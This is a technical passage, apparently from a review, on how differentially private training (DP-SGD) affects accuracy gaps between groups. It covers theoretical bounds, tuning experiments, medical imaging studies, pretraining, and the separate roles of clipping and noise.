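The calculation does not apply if the group shares patterns with others. If the rest of the data make one label 95% likely, a model could ignore the group's own record and still be right 95% of the time at any ε, because a pattern supported by thousands of records does not depend on any one of them. For instance, a private model could learn from tweets in Standard American English that "love" is usually positive and apply this to tweets in African-American English. Privacy would limit only what the model could learn from expressions found only in the rarer dialect.

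### Long-tailed data and the accuracy of small groups

Sanyal and colleagues extended this reasoning from one group to a whole population. They assume a few common subpopulations and a very large number of rare ones, whose labels can't be predicted from one another. The number of rare subpopulations grows in proportion to the training set, so the average number of records in each stays the same. They measure unfairness as the error on the rare subpopulations minus the overall error.

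Sanyal and colleagues start their proof from a limit on what a private algorithm can learn about any subpopulation with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records. If two labels are equally likely, the algorithm must mislabel such a subpopulation with a probability of more than 1/6. An algorithm that does well on the common subpopulations can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail on many of the rare ones. The gap they can prove between overall accuracy and accuracy on rare subpopulations grows as ε shrinks and as the rare subpopulations become more numerous relative to the training data.

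This result covers only very small groups. At ε = 0.1 it applies to subpopulations with up to five records, and at ε = 1 it applies to none with even one record. However small ε is, the subpopulation must also have fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) records, which is about 11 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The gap the result can establish is also modest, at most 13 percentage points when there are two equally likely labels and 20% of the population is in rare subpopulations.

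Another theorem by Sanyal and colleagues appears much stronger. It applies to any private algorithm with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations with more than one training record. For some populations, such an algorithm has an overall error of at most 2.5%, but its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher.

However, their proof uses ten times as many rare subpopulations as training records, and together these subpopulations make up at most 26% of the population. The average rare subpopulation therefore has at most 0.026 training records, and about 97% have none. The proof also assumes at least ten possible labels, none with a probability above 10%. A non-private learner would also have to guess the labels of the missing subpopulations, so its gap would be well over 50 points too. The theorem shows that a model can be accurate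 overall and fail rare groups, but not that privacy causes the failure.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extremely strict privacy can narrow the accuracy gap, because the algorithm becomes inaccurate on the common subpopulations too. With 100,000 records and eight common subpopulations each making up 10% of the population, this happens at an ε of about 0.00008, far below any value used in practice.

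Their experiments provide more direct evidence about privacy. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at several values of ε. Among models with high overall accuracy, stricter privacy widened the accuracy gap between the rare subpopulations and the population as a whole. They found the same pattern with private random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the records of about 21,000 law students. The effect is therefore not confined to DP-SGD or neural networks.

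The CelebA results also show that the theory is incomplete. The researchers used 11 attributes, such as hair colour, to divide the photographs into subpopulations, and counted those with fewer than 40 test images as rare. The training set was eight times as large as the test set, so some of these subpopulations probably had around 300 training images, far more than the theorems cover. When the researchers chose 11 different attributes, which produced subpopulations of similar sizes, private training did not have the same effect on the small ones. They concluded that private training harms some small subpopulations much more than others of the same size.

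### How the effect of privacy shrinks as data grow

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) object in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that impossibility results usually rely on unrealistic cases. They calculate how much a private model's fairness can differ from that of the best non-private model of the same type. The difference shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

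The argument depends on the confidence margin, which is the score that a model gives to the correct label minus the highest score it gives to any other. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. A small change in the model's parameters can change the margin only slightly. If the margin is 2 and the noise added for privacy can shift it by at most 0.5, the prediction stays correct. If the margin is 0.1, the same noise could make the prediction wrong.

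A group's accuracy can change a lot only if the parameters move far or many of its members have small margins. Mangold and colleagues proved that the change in accuracy between two models is at most the distance between their parameters multiplied by the group's average of L/|ρ|, where ρ is the margin and L is the maximum rate at which the margin can change with the parameters. The same reasoning applies to accuracy parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and, for two labels, demographic parity, because all can be calculated from accuracies within subgroups.

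The remaining step is to limit how far privacy moves the parameters. For a method that adds noise to the finished model, Mangold and colleagues showed that, with high probability,

|F(private) − F(non-private)| ≤ C · √p/(nε),

where F is a group's fairness level, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training records. C depends on the group's margins, the loss function, δ and the required certainty. For DP-SGD the bound has the same form apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the data or ε halves it, while quadrupling the number of parameters doubles it.

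To test whether these guarantees are useful in practice, the researchers trained logistic regression models at ε = 1 and compared men and women. On the recorded attributes of 182,339 CelebA images, the private model's equal opportunity level was guaranteed, with 99% probability, to be within 10.4 percentage points of the non-private model's. On folktables, a set of US census survey data with 1,498,050 training records, the bound was 0.17 points. The private models they sampled were usually much closer to the non-private model than the guarantee required.

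If a company could not share its original model, it could give an auditor a private version, and the auditor could use the guarantee to calculate how unfair the original might be.

The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, as in regularised logistic regression. Deep networks do not have such a loss function, and Mangold and colleagues say that a tight bound on how far privacy moves a deep network's parameters would be hard to find. They also stress that the non-private model they use for comparison may itself be unfair.

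### Groups of a few records and groups of thousands

The bound contains the size of the whole dataset but not the size of the group. The confidence margin reconciles it with the one-record calculation. If the margin is ignored, the bound may seem to imply that, with a large enough dataset, privacy does not reduce accuracy even for a group with one record, which would contradict that calculation.

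With the loss functions that Mangold and colleagues consider, one record among n can move the best parameters by an amount proportional to at most 1/n. If a model trained only on the other records would have no margin on a group of fixed size, then adding the group's records gives it a margin that is also at most proportional to 1/n. The noise shrinks at the same rate, so more data about other people does not improve the guarantee for this group. If the group grows along with the dataset, or its labels follow patterns it shares with other records, its margins need not shrink, and the effect of the noise fades as n grows.

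The conflict in principle therefore concerns groups with few records whose labels the model cannot infer from other data. The limit in the table hardly matters for a group with ten records at ε = 1, or for one with a hundred at ε = 0.1. The limit cannot explain why Bagdasaryan and colleagues' private model did so badly on the digit 8, which had 500 training images. The cause must be DP-SGD itself or the difficulty of learning a complicated pattern privately. Sanyal and colleagues note that some tasks require far more data with privacy than without it, so there may be no private method that reaches the limit, even when it is high.

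Privacy can still reduce accuracy for a group of thousands if the group contains many rare subgroups. A hospital may have thousands of patients from one ethnic minority but only one or two with each of several unusual conditions. If such cases are more common in that minority than among other patients, privacy could widen the accuracy gap between the two groups even though neither is small. Developers may not be able to detect this by counting records, because the subpopulations that matter depend on how the model represents the data. Feldman notes that these subpopulations need not match any category a person would recognise.

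## The view that good training and enough data close the gap

Some researchers attribute the wider accuracy gaps in early studies mainly to poor training of the private models. DP-SGD adds noise at every step, and a fixed privacy budget limits the number of steps, so settings that suit ordinary training often work badly. On this view, poor training lowers accuracy overall, and the small and difficult groups lose the most. A developer with suitable settings and enough records from each group could then avoid most of the widening.

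Results on chest X-rays show how much training matters. Suriyakumar and colleagues' private X-ray model did no better than chance at ε = 0.84. Three years later, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.86 at ε = 1 on a different collection of chest X-rays. The tasks differed, but the slightly looser privacy cannot explain such a large difference in performance.

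### Settings chosen for private training

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, objected that earlier studies had usually trained private models with DP-SGD using the hyperparameters of a good non-private model, such as its learning rate, batch size and number of layers. To separate the effect of privacy from that of unsuitable hyperparameters, they compared a non-private model, a private model with the same hyperparameters, and a private model with its own hyperparameters.

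They used five datasets of personal records: Adult; two samples of Californian census survey data, for predicting income and employment; LSAC, law school records for predicting who passes the bar exam; and COMPAS, criminal records for predicting re-arrest. They searched 288 combinations of settings without privacy and 864 with it, and kept the combination with the highest AUC. They then compared the best-served and worst-served groups, defined by sex and race together, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

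| Dataset | AUC, non-private | AUC, private, copied settings | AUC, private, own settings | AUC gap, non-private | AUC gap, private, copied settings | AUC gap, private, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| Census income | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.882 | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 |
| Census employment | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.870 | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 |
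| LSAC | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.686 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

With its own settings, the private model came within 0.014 of the non-private model's AUC on every dataset except LSAC. Its AUC gap was smaller than the non-private model's on three datasets. The private model also came closer to demographic parity on all five datasets, to equalized odds on four, and to predictive parity on three. Predictive parity requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in each group. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise may stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, but they did not test this.

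These results show less about the widening than they may seem to, because tuning can only remove a widening that exists. Demelius and colleagues applied significance tests to the published figures and found that the model with copied settings had a wider AUC gap than the non-private model on only two datasets, Adult and census income. Tuning removed the widening on census income but did not significantly reduce it on Adult.

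Some of the groups were also very small. The Adult test data included only 60 women in the category for Native Americans, and probably few of them earned more than $50,000. On that dataset, the tuned private model had an equalized odds gap of exactly 0.8 in all ten runs, which suggests that a few people determined the figure.

### Two large studies of chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues tested the view on a more realistic scale. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public photographs of ordinary objects and scenes, then trained it privately on two collections of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, with about 224,000 images, the private model's AUC was 0.892 at ε = 8, compared with 0.900 without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, with about 377,000 images, it was 0.795, compared with 0.811. At ε = 1, the private models still reached 0.863 and 0.764.

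The researchers attribute this mainly to four choices. They used a network without batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information between images and so does not work with DP-SGD. They trained on batches of 4,096 X-rays, chose the noise multiplier carefully, and averaged the model's weights during training. Averaging does not weaken DP-SGD's privacy guarantee, which covers every intermediate version of the model. However, private training on CheXpert at ε = 8 took 42 hours on Google's specialised chips, compared with about one hour for non-private training.

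To measure fairness, Berrada and colleagues subtracted each group's AUC from the AUC for all patients and averaged the results over 20 runs. On MIMIC-CXR, they grouped patients by age, sex, race, type of health insurance, and some combinations of these. At ε = 8, the private models did not have systematically larger gaps than the non-private ones. The average difference was close to zero for both small and large groups, but it varied more between small groups.

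An average near zero can hide losses for some groups. The largest gap was smaller in the private models than in the non-private ones when the researchers grouped patients by age or insurance, but larger when they grouped them by race or sex. This gap also grew as they lowered ε from 8 to 0.5. They measured only AUC, which does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold for a positive result, so their findings do not rule out a wider gap in missed diagnoses.

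Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with clinical data in *Private, fair and accurate*. They used 193,311 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled by hand, setting aside 39,809 for testing. They pretrained a small network of 4.9 million parameters on other chest X-rays and chose separate settings for private training, including a learning rate ten times as high as for non-private training. The AUC across eight findings fell from 0.897 without privacy to 0.874 with it.

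The same researchers also trained models to detect pancreatic cancer in 1,625 CT scans. At ε = 8 the private model was not significantly worse than the non-private one, but with 325 test scans they could have detected only a fairly large difference. They compared patients by age, sex and other illnesses, using the accuracy gap as one of their measures, and concluded that privacy had largely not increased discrimination.

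The privacy guarantee for the German X-rays applies to each image rather than each patient, although the 45,016 patients averaged more than four images each. Berrada and colleagues also treated images from the same patient as independent.

Other medical tasks have lost much more accuracy. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a study of skin photographs in which accuracy fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3. Good private training has worked well for chest X-rays, but that does not show it would work for every kind of medical data.

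### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Berrada and colleagues also examined whether wider gaps are specific to private models or common to all models of similar accuracy. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, treating its ten classes as groups. The private model at ε = 8 was 81% accurate overall, compared with 93% for the non-private one, and its accuracy varied more between classes. They then stopped non-private training early, at about 80% accuracy. The resulting model's accuracy on cats, the worst class, was about as low as the private model's.

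The result held throughout training. At ε = 8, 16 and 50, the private models were at least as accurate on cats as a non-private model with the same overall accuracy. If DP-SGD especially reduced accuracy on difficult classes, the private models should have been less accurate on cats than the non-private model.

This comparison depends on averaging the weights. When the researchers trained 50 private models at each ε without averaging, the results for each class varied so much that they could not tell which class did worst. One model might label too many animals as dogs and miss many cats, while another did the reverse. In some runs the model recognised only about 45% of cats. Averaging the weights removed much of this variation. Non-private models of similar accuracy varied far less. A researcher who examines only the final step of one private run could therefore mistake a random fluctuation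 for a lasting disadvantage.

But a comparison at equal accuracy does not measure the full effect of privacy. Nobody would normally deploy a non-private model with 80% accuracy when the same network can reach 93%. The realistic alternative to the private model is the 93% model, which has a smaller gap. The experiment suggests that the gap widens as overall accuracy falls, so better private training should reduce both problems, but it does not show that the loss of accuracy falls equally on everyone.

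The pattern also did not hold when a class was very small. Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images in the training data to a half, a quarter and a tenth, and kept the other classes at full size. At a half and a quarter, the private model's accuracy on cats was comparable to that of non-private models with similar overall accuracy. At a tenth, or about 500 images, the private model labelled no images as cats, although its overall accuracy was about 75%.

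Private models also recognised cars, an easier class, as well as non-private models did when trained on a half or a quarter of the usual number of car examples. With a tenth, non-private models with the same overall accuracy did much better on cars. The researchers conclude that equal treatment may require a minimum number of examples, which depends on the data and on how much the group resembles others. This fits the bound of Mangold and colleagues, which tightens as the training set grows but guarantees little for a group that stays small.

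### A re-test on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues tested whether tuning reliably removes the widening of the gap. They compared men and women in Adult, LSAC and COMPAS; people with and without difficulty seeing in census employment data; people with and without glasses in the CelebA photographs; and the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, with about 90% of the 8s removed.

All the main private models had ε = 5. For the three smaller datasets of personal records, the researchers tried all 128 combinations of non-private settings and all 384 of private settings. For the other datasets, they randomly sampled 50 non-private and 150 private combinations. They let the private model with copied settings use its best clipping threshold, which made it a stronger baseline than the one in the 2023 study.

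Private training with copied settings significantly widened the accuracy gap on four datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, private, copied settings | Accuracy, private, tuned | Gap, non-private | Gap, private, copied settings | Gap, private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
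| COMPAS | 65.3 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| CelebA | 96.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 97.8 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

Tuning significantly raised overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it eliminated the widening of the accuracy gap only on COMPAS. The model with copied settings had done little better than chance on that dataset, so there was much room for improvement. On Adult, the widening was under one percentage point before tuning, and tuning reduced it slightly. On CelebA and MNIST, tuning did not narrow the gap.

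The digits show how tuning for overall accuracy can miss a small group. The 8s made up about 1% of the training data, so recognising them would barely raise the average accuracy on similar data, which the search was maximising. Demelius and colleagues considered searching for accuracy and fairness together, but their results suggest that this would not have helped much, because the gap varied little among their most accurate private models.

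Widening on one fairness measure did not predict widening on another. For the employment data, private training with copied settings left the accuracy gap below one point but increased the equalized odds gap from 41.8 to 47.7 points, and tuning only reduced it to 47.6. On LSAC, the only gap that widened significantly was in a score that combines precision with the share of positive cases found.

COMPAS gave the most misleading result. The difference in the rate of positive predictions for men and women was 26 percentage points without privacy, 5 with private training and copied settings, and 27 with private training after tuning. The model with copied settings was nearly useless, but it was by far the fairest by demographic parity. Tuning restored its accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap, but also brought back the original difference in positive predictions.

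On the employment data, tuning improved none of the fairness measures, but this holds only if the comparison starts from the best clipping threshold. With the worst threshold, the model with copied settings was 66.3% accurate and had an accuracy gap of 8.8 points, compared with 83.2% and 0.5 points with the best threshold. Choosing the threshold well had already produced most of the improvement on this dataset, although Demelius and colleagues found that it did not help consistently on the others.

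The re-test partly supports the idea that accuracy and fairness improve together. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, settings that gave higher accuracy usually gave smaller gaps too. However, each comparison used five training runs, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of tests, so a few of the significant results could be due to chance.

The re-test also did not cover everything that Berrada and colleagues recommend. It used small networks trained from scratch for at most 40 epochs, with batches of 256 or 512, so a defender of good training could fairly reply that the search covered only a narrow range of methods. But if a developer needs a large pretrained network and batches of thousands of images to avoid widening the gap, tuning alone is not a dependable remedy.

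### Model size

Many researchers expected large models to do badly under DP-SGD because the total amount of noise grows with the number of parameters. The noise in each of the gradient's p coordinates has standard deviation σC (the noise multiplier times the clipping threshold), so the length of the whole noise vector is about

σC√p.

Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the length of the noise vector. The useful signal does not grow in the same way, because clipping limits each example's gradient to length C however many parameters the model has.

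At ε = 8, the CheXpert model lost less than 0.01 of its AUC, even though the noise was nearly twice as long as the largest possible sum of the clipped gradients. The model had 72 million parameters and σ was 0.91, so the noise had a length of about 7,700C. A batch of 4,096 clipped gradients can add up to at most 4,096C, even if they all point the same way.

This is possible because the noise is spread over millions of directions. Its standard deviation along any single direction is 0.91C, while the gradients of the examples in a batch can add up along a direction they share. Even a group with 0.1% of the images would contribute about four images per batch, and their gradients could add up to as much as 4C in a common direction. Neither 0.91C nor 4C depends on p. The noise in the other directions does harm only if the model's predictions are sensitive to parameter changes in those directions.

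Berrada and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the error of any private method grows with the number of parameters. They also cite later proofs that the error need not grow, or grows only slowly, under extra assumptions, such as gradients that stay within a few directions. Pretraining may help create such conditions, since the model already has useful features and needs only limited adjustment.

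Large models have done well in practice. On ImageNet at ε = 8, a pretrained network with 947 million parameters reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 87% for one with 255 million. However, the researchers trained only the last layer of these networks privately, so most of the parameters received no noise. Their result on Places-365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scenes, is better evidence that large models can tolerate the noise. There they trained all the layers of the 255-million-parameter network, which reached 58.2% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 60.8% without privacy.

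These comparisons provide little evidence about fairness between groups. Berrada and colleagues compared model sizes only on overall accuracy, and their group results for X-rays come from the 72-million-parameter network. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a single small network, and Demelius and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed. The X-ray studies show that privacy need not widen gaps much in either a small or a fairly large network, but they do not separate the effect of size from the effects of data, pretraining and other settings.

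### Public pretraining

A model pretrained on public data has less to learn during private fine-tuning. A network that already recognises edges, textures and shapes can reach good accuracy in fewer noisy steps. On ImageNet at ε = 8, the pretrained model of Berrada and colleagues was more than twice as accurate as the best private model trained from scratch. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the data used for pretraining.

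Tramèr et al. (2024), whose argument Xu and Chen summarise, object that the usual benchmarks make this approach look better than it is. Researchers often pretrain on one collection of internet photographs and fine-tune on another, such as ImageNet followed by CIFAR-10, so the public data already contain most of what the model needs to know about the "private" data. A hospital or bank may have no public data so similar to its own.

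Berrada and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of ImageNet and Places-365 images from their largest pretraining collection. This does not answer the objection, because photographs of the same kinds of objects remain. Training only the last layer was enough on ImageNet but not on their other datasets, and they suggest that ImageNet may be closer to the pretraining data.

Their X-ray results are a better answer, since photographs of everyday objects look nothing like chest X-rays. The German X-ray study does not help here because its researchers pretrained on other X-rays.

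Xu and Chen pretrained models on ordinary images, then fine-tuned and tested them on rotated ones at ε = 3, to see what happens as the two kinds of data become less alike. They trained both the small network and ResNet-18, a larger standard network, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as the rotation angle increased.

| Model and data | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
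| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

ResNet-18 was 21 percentage points ahead of the small network on upright photographs but 12 points behind when the photographs were rotated by 67.5°. The model that benefited most from similar data was therefore also the one most harmed by the change. Xu and Chen also derived an upper limit on the loss of a simple two-layer network, and this limit rises with the angle. They argue that pretraining could be worse than starting from scratch if the difference in the data is large enough.

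Privacy may not explain the whole drop. The researchers took the fine-tuning images from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has only 10,000 images, and a non-private model might also struggle to adapt to rotated photographs with so few examples. The X-ray results also show that private training can work well despite a large visual difference when there are hundreds of thousands of training images.

The rotation experiment measured only overall accuracy, but the same problem could affect groups unequally. If the public data represent one group well and another badly, the model has to learn more about the second group during private training, perhaps from few records. Xu and Chen note that over 45% of ImageNet's images come from the United States and only 3% from China and India together. A model pretrained on ImageNet could need more adjustment for photographs from India or China.

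Earlier experiments also show that pretraining alone does not stop private training from widening the gaps between groups. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' face model and Hansen and colleagues' hair-colour model both started from pretrained networks, and their gaps still widened, though the groups that lost most were very small.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning uses the private data again, so it weakens the privacy guarantee unless the developer accounts for it. Even the chosen settings can reveal information about the data. If training fails at a high learning rate only when one very unusual record is present, then publishing a low learning rate gives a hint that the record was in the data.

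Adding up the privacy loss from every training run gives a very weak guarantee. If a developer trained 384 models at ε = 5 each and released them all, simple composition would give a total of ε = 1,920. Releasing only the best model reveals much less. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed that settings can leak private information, and they proved limits on the privacy loss from a private random search, in which the developer tries randomly chosen settings and publishes only the best model.

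Santana de Oliveira and colleagues calculated the total privacy loss for their own study. They divided the training data into five parts and trained on four at a time, so each record was used in four runs at ε = 5, which adds up to 20. They added 2 for the search, using a theorem by Papernot and Steinke, and 5 for training the final model, giving a total of ε = 27, more than five times the figure for the final run. The calculation assumes a randomised search, but the researchers elsewhere describe their search as exhaustive, so the true limit may be higher.

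They trained the private model with copied settings once, using the whole privacy budget of ε = 27. The tuned model had a higher AUC on all five datasets, even though its final training used only ε = 5. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore improve accuracy and some measures of fairness by using most of it to find good settings. But ε = 27 is far above the limit of 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues consider reasonable.

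Copying settings from a non-private model does not avoid the problem if the developer found them with the same private data. Those earlier runs had no privacy protection, so the privacy budget cannot validly include them. The ε = 5 in the re-test by Demelius and colleagues likewise covers one training run and leaves out the search. They cite 2024 work in which attacks on tuned models extracted much less information than the theoretical limits allow, and hardly any in realistic conditions. They also expect that a private search would give similar fairness results, because private settings with similar accuracy had similar gaps in their experiments.

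## How clipping and noise each widen the gap

Clipping in DP-SGD reduces the influence of examples with large gradients, which tend to be the ones the model has not yet learned. The noise is the same size for everyone, so it does more harm to a group whose combined gradient is small or whose predictions are sensitive to parameter changes. Researchers have derived formulas for both effects but disagree about which matters more.

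### One batch in numbers

An invented batch of 256 examples has 254 from a majority group and 2 from a minority group. The model has learned the majority fairly well, so each majority gradient has length 0.8, while each minority gradient has length 10. Within each group, all the gradients point the same way. The clipping threshold is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each coordinate. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) used the same batch size, threshold and noise on MNIST at ε = 5.90. Their average batch had about 2 images of the scarce digit 8.

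In the table, a group's pull is the length of the sum of its gradients, which measures how strongly the group pushes the parameters in its own direction.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Pull before clipping | 203.2 | 20 |
| Share of the total | 91% | 9% |
| Pull after clipping | 203.2 | 2 |
| Share of the total | 99% | 1% |
| Pull after clipping, divided by the noise | 254 | 2.5 |

Clipping leaves the majority's pull unchanged but removes nine tenths of the minority's. It also disables a correction that ordinary training provides, in which a group's pull grows as the model's errors on that group grow. If the minority's gradients grew to length 100, its pull would rise to 200 without clipping, about half the total, but would stay at 2 with clipping.

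A pull of 2.5 times the noise is weak, but it can still build up over many batches because the noise points in a new random direction each time. If the minority pulled the same way for 100 batches, its pull would add up to 200, while the noise along that direction would grow only to about 8. Clipping or noise alone would do less harm. Without clipping, the minority's pull would be 25 times the noise in a single batch, and without noise, its small pulls would add up without random error. This fits the digit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which clipping and noise together did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

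Longer training does not solve the problem if the privacy budget is fixed because, as Xu and Chen note, the variance of the noise must then grow in proportion to the number of steps. Four times as many steps would double the standard deviation of the noise at each step. The minority's accumulated pull and the accumulated noise would then both be four times as large.

### A clipping term and a noise term

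Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, worked out how one step of DP-SGD changes a group's expected loss. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by its slope and curvature, did this once for an ordinary step and once for a private one, and subtracted. For group a, the expected loss after the step is approximately the sum of three parts:

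Ordinary training: L(θ; D_a) − η⟨g_a, g_D⟩ + (η²/2) · E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B]

Clipping: η⟨g_a, g_D − ḡ_D⟩ + (η²/2) · (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])

Noise: (η²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the current parameters, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), and L(θ; D_a) for the average loss on the group's data D_a.
- g_a, g_D and g_B are the average gradients of the group, the whole dataset and the random batch. A bar marks the same average after clipping.
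- ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. It is large when both are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles.
- H_a is the Hessian of the group's loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. Tr(H_a), its trace, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters.
- C is the clipping threshold, σ is the noise multiplier, and E is an average over random batches.

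The group's excessive risk for that step is the sum of the clipping and noise terms. The main part of the clipping term is η⟨g_a, g_D − ḡ_D⟩. Clipping hurts a group when it removes part of the overall gradient that points in the group's direction. Suppose the two groups' gradients in the worked batch are at right angles. An ordinary step would lower the minority's loss by about η × 10 × 20/256, or 0.78η. With clipping, the step lowers it by only 0.078η, so the minority's loss ends up 0.70η higher than it would after an ordinary step. Clipping doesn't raise the majority's loss, because everything it removed pointed in the minority's direction. The rest of the clipping term, which involves the Hessian, was negligible in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

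### Why the noise term depends on curvature

The effect of curvature is easiest to see in a model with one parameter. If noise moves the parameter by a random amount z, a group's loss changes by about (slope × z) + ½ (curvature × z²). The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, but the curvature term does not, because z² is never negative. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises a group's expected loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by ten times as much, 0.1, if the curvature is 20. In a model with many parameters, the curvatures for the individual parameters add up to the trace of the Hessian.

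Tran and colleagues link curvature to the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier that outputs a probability f_k for each class k, the trace for one example is

‖x‖² · (1 − Σ f_k²),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of input values. The second factor is largest when the model gives every class the same probability, and zero when it is certain. Examples near the boundary therefore have the highest curvature. The input length matters too: doubling it quadruples the trace. It also doubles the gradient, which makes clipping more likely.

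The two terms can harm different examples. The table applies the formulas to a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1.

| Probability given to the correct class | Gradient length | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

Examples that the model confidently gets wrong have the largest gradients, so clipping affects them most, but their curvature is as low as that of examples it confidently gets right. Examples the model is undecided about have the highest curvature, so noise affects them most. A group could therefore suffer from clipping early in training, when the model is often wrong about it, and from noise later, when its examples are close to the decision boundary.

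Noise can widen the gap without any clipping. Tran and colleagues analysed output perturbation, the method of adding noise only to the finished model. The difference between a group's excessive risk and that of the whole population is then about

½ Δ²σ² · |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|,

where Δ is the most that one record can move the parameters and H is the Hessian for the whole population. They trained logistic regression models this way, with 100 runs at each setting and ε between 0.005 and 0.5. Groups with larger traces had larger excessive risk, and the relationship weakened as ε grew.

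### What the derivation assumes

The decomposition requires a loss that is twice differentiable in the parameters, which strictly speaking rules out common ReLU networks because their outputs have kinks. The published version by Tran and colleagues also includes a remainder that grows with the cube of the step's length, so the formula is accurate only for small steps.

The formula also covers only a single step, with private and ordinary training starting from the same parameters, whereas a user cares about the finished model. Esipova and colleagues point out that adding up the terms from each step does not give the final excessive risk, because the two kinds of training soon reach different parameters.

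The proof's noise term is also too large by a factor of b², where b is the batch size. The proof adds noise with standard deviation σC directly to the average gradient, whereas in DP-SGD the developer adds it to the sum of the gradients and then divides by b. The error makes no difference when comparing the noise terms of two groups, but it can change whether noise or clipping looks worse. At a learning rate of 0.01, clipping in the worked batch adds about 0.007 to the minority's loss per step. By the printed formula, noise would add more than that once the trace exceeded 220. With the noise term divided by 256², the trace would have to exceed 14 million, or about 180 for each of the 80,522 parameters in the MNIST network of Esipova and colleagues.

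Tran and colleagues also derived a condition under which clipping certainly harms group a more than group b:

‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2)C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2),

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. This result needs stronger assumptions, including a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and gradients that vary little between batches. It supports the idea that groups with long gradients lose more, but it misses many cases of harm. In the worked batch, the minority's gradients would need a length of about 577 to meet the condition, although clipping already removes 90% of its pull at length 10. The condition also becomes harder to meet as group a shrinks, so it is little use for explaining harm to very small groups.

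### Length and direction

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of the batch gradient. If every gradient in a batch had length 10 and the threshold were 1, clipping would shrink them all to a tenth of their length. The batch gradient would keep its direction, and without noise a learning rate ten times as high would undo the change. When clipping shortens some gradients more than others, it turns the batch gradient towards the groups whose gradients it shortened less, and changing the learning rate can't correct the direction.

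In the worked batch, if the groups' gradients are at right angles, clipping shortens the batch gradient by only 0.5% but turns it by about 5 degrees, so that it points almost exactly in the direction of the majority's gradient. Esipova and colleagues split the clipping term into a part due to the change in length and a part due to the change in direction. By their formula, the change in direction accounts for more than 99% of the minority's loss from clipping in this batch.

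To test whether direction matters more than length over a whole training run, they trained two models without noise on MNIST, with the digit 8 made scarce as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment. At each step, one model moved in the direction of the unclipped gradient by the length of the clipped one, and the other moved in the direction of the clipped gradient by the length of the unclipped one.

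| Error kept from clipping | Accuracy on the digit 2 | Accuracy on the digit 8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 12.7 |

The wrong direction did more harm than the wrong length, mostly to the scarce digit. Esipova and colleagues do not report an ordinary model trained under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much harm each error did. Their main MNIST results include a non-private model, but it reached only 84.3% on the digit 8, well below the model with wrong lengths, so its settings were probably different. They also do not report how much these results vary between runs.

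The experiment also cannot show whether clipping or noise widens the gap more, because neither model had noise. In the main results, full DP-SGD reached only 26.3% on the digit 8. If the two sets of results are even roughly comparable, changes in direction alone cannot explain a result that low.

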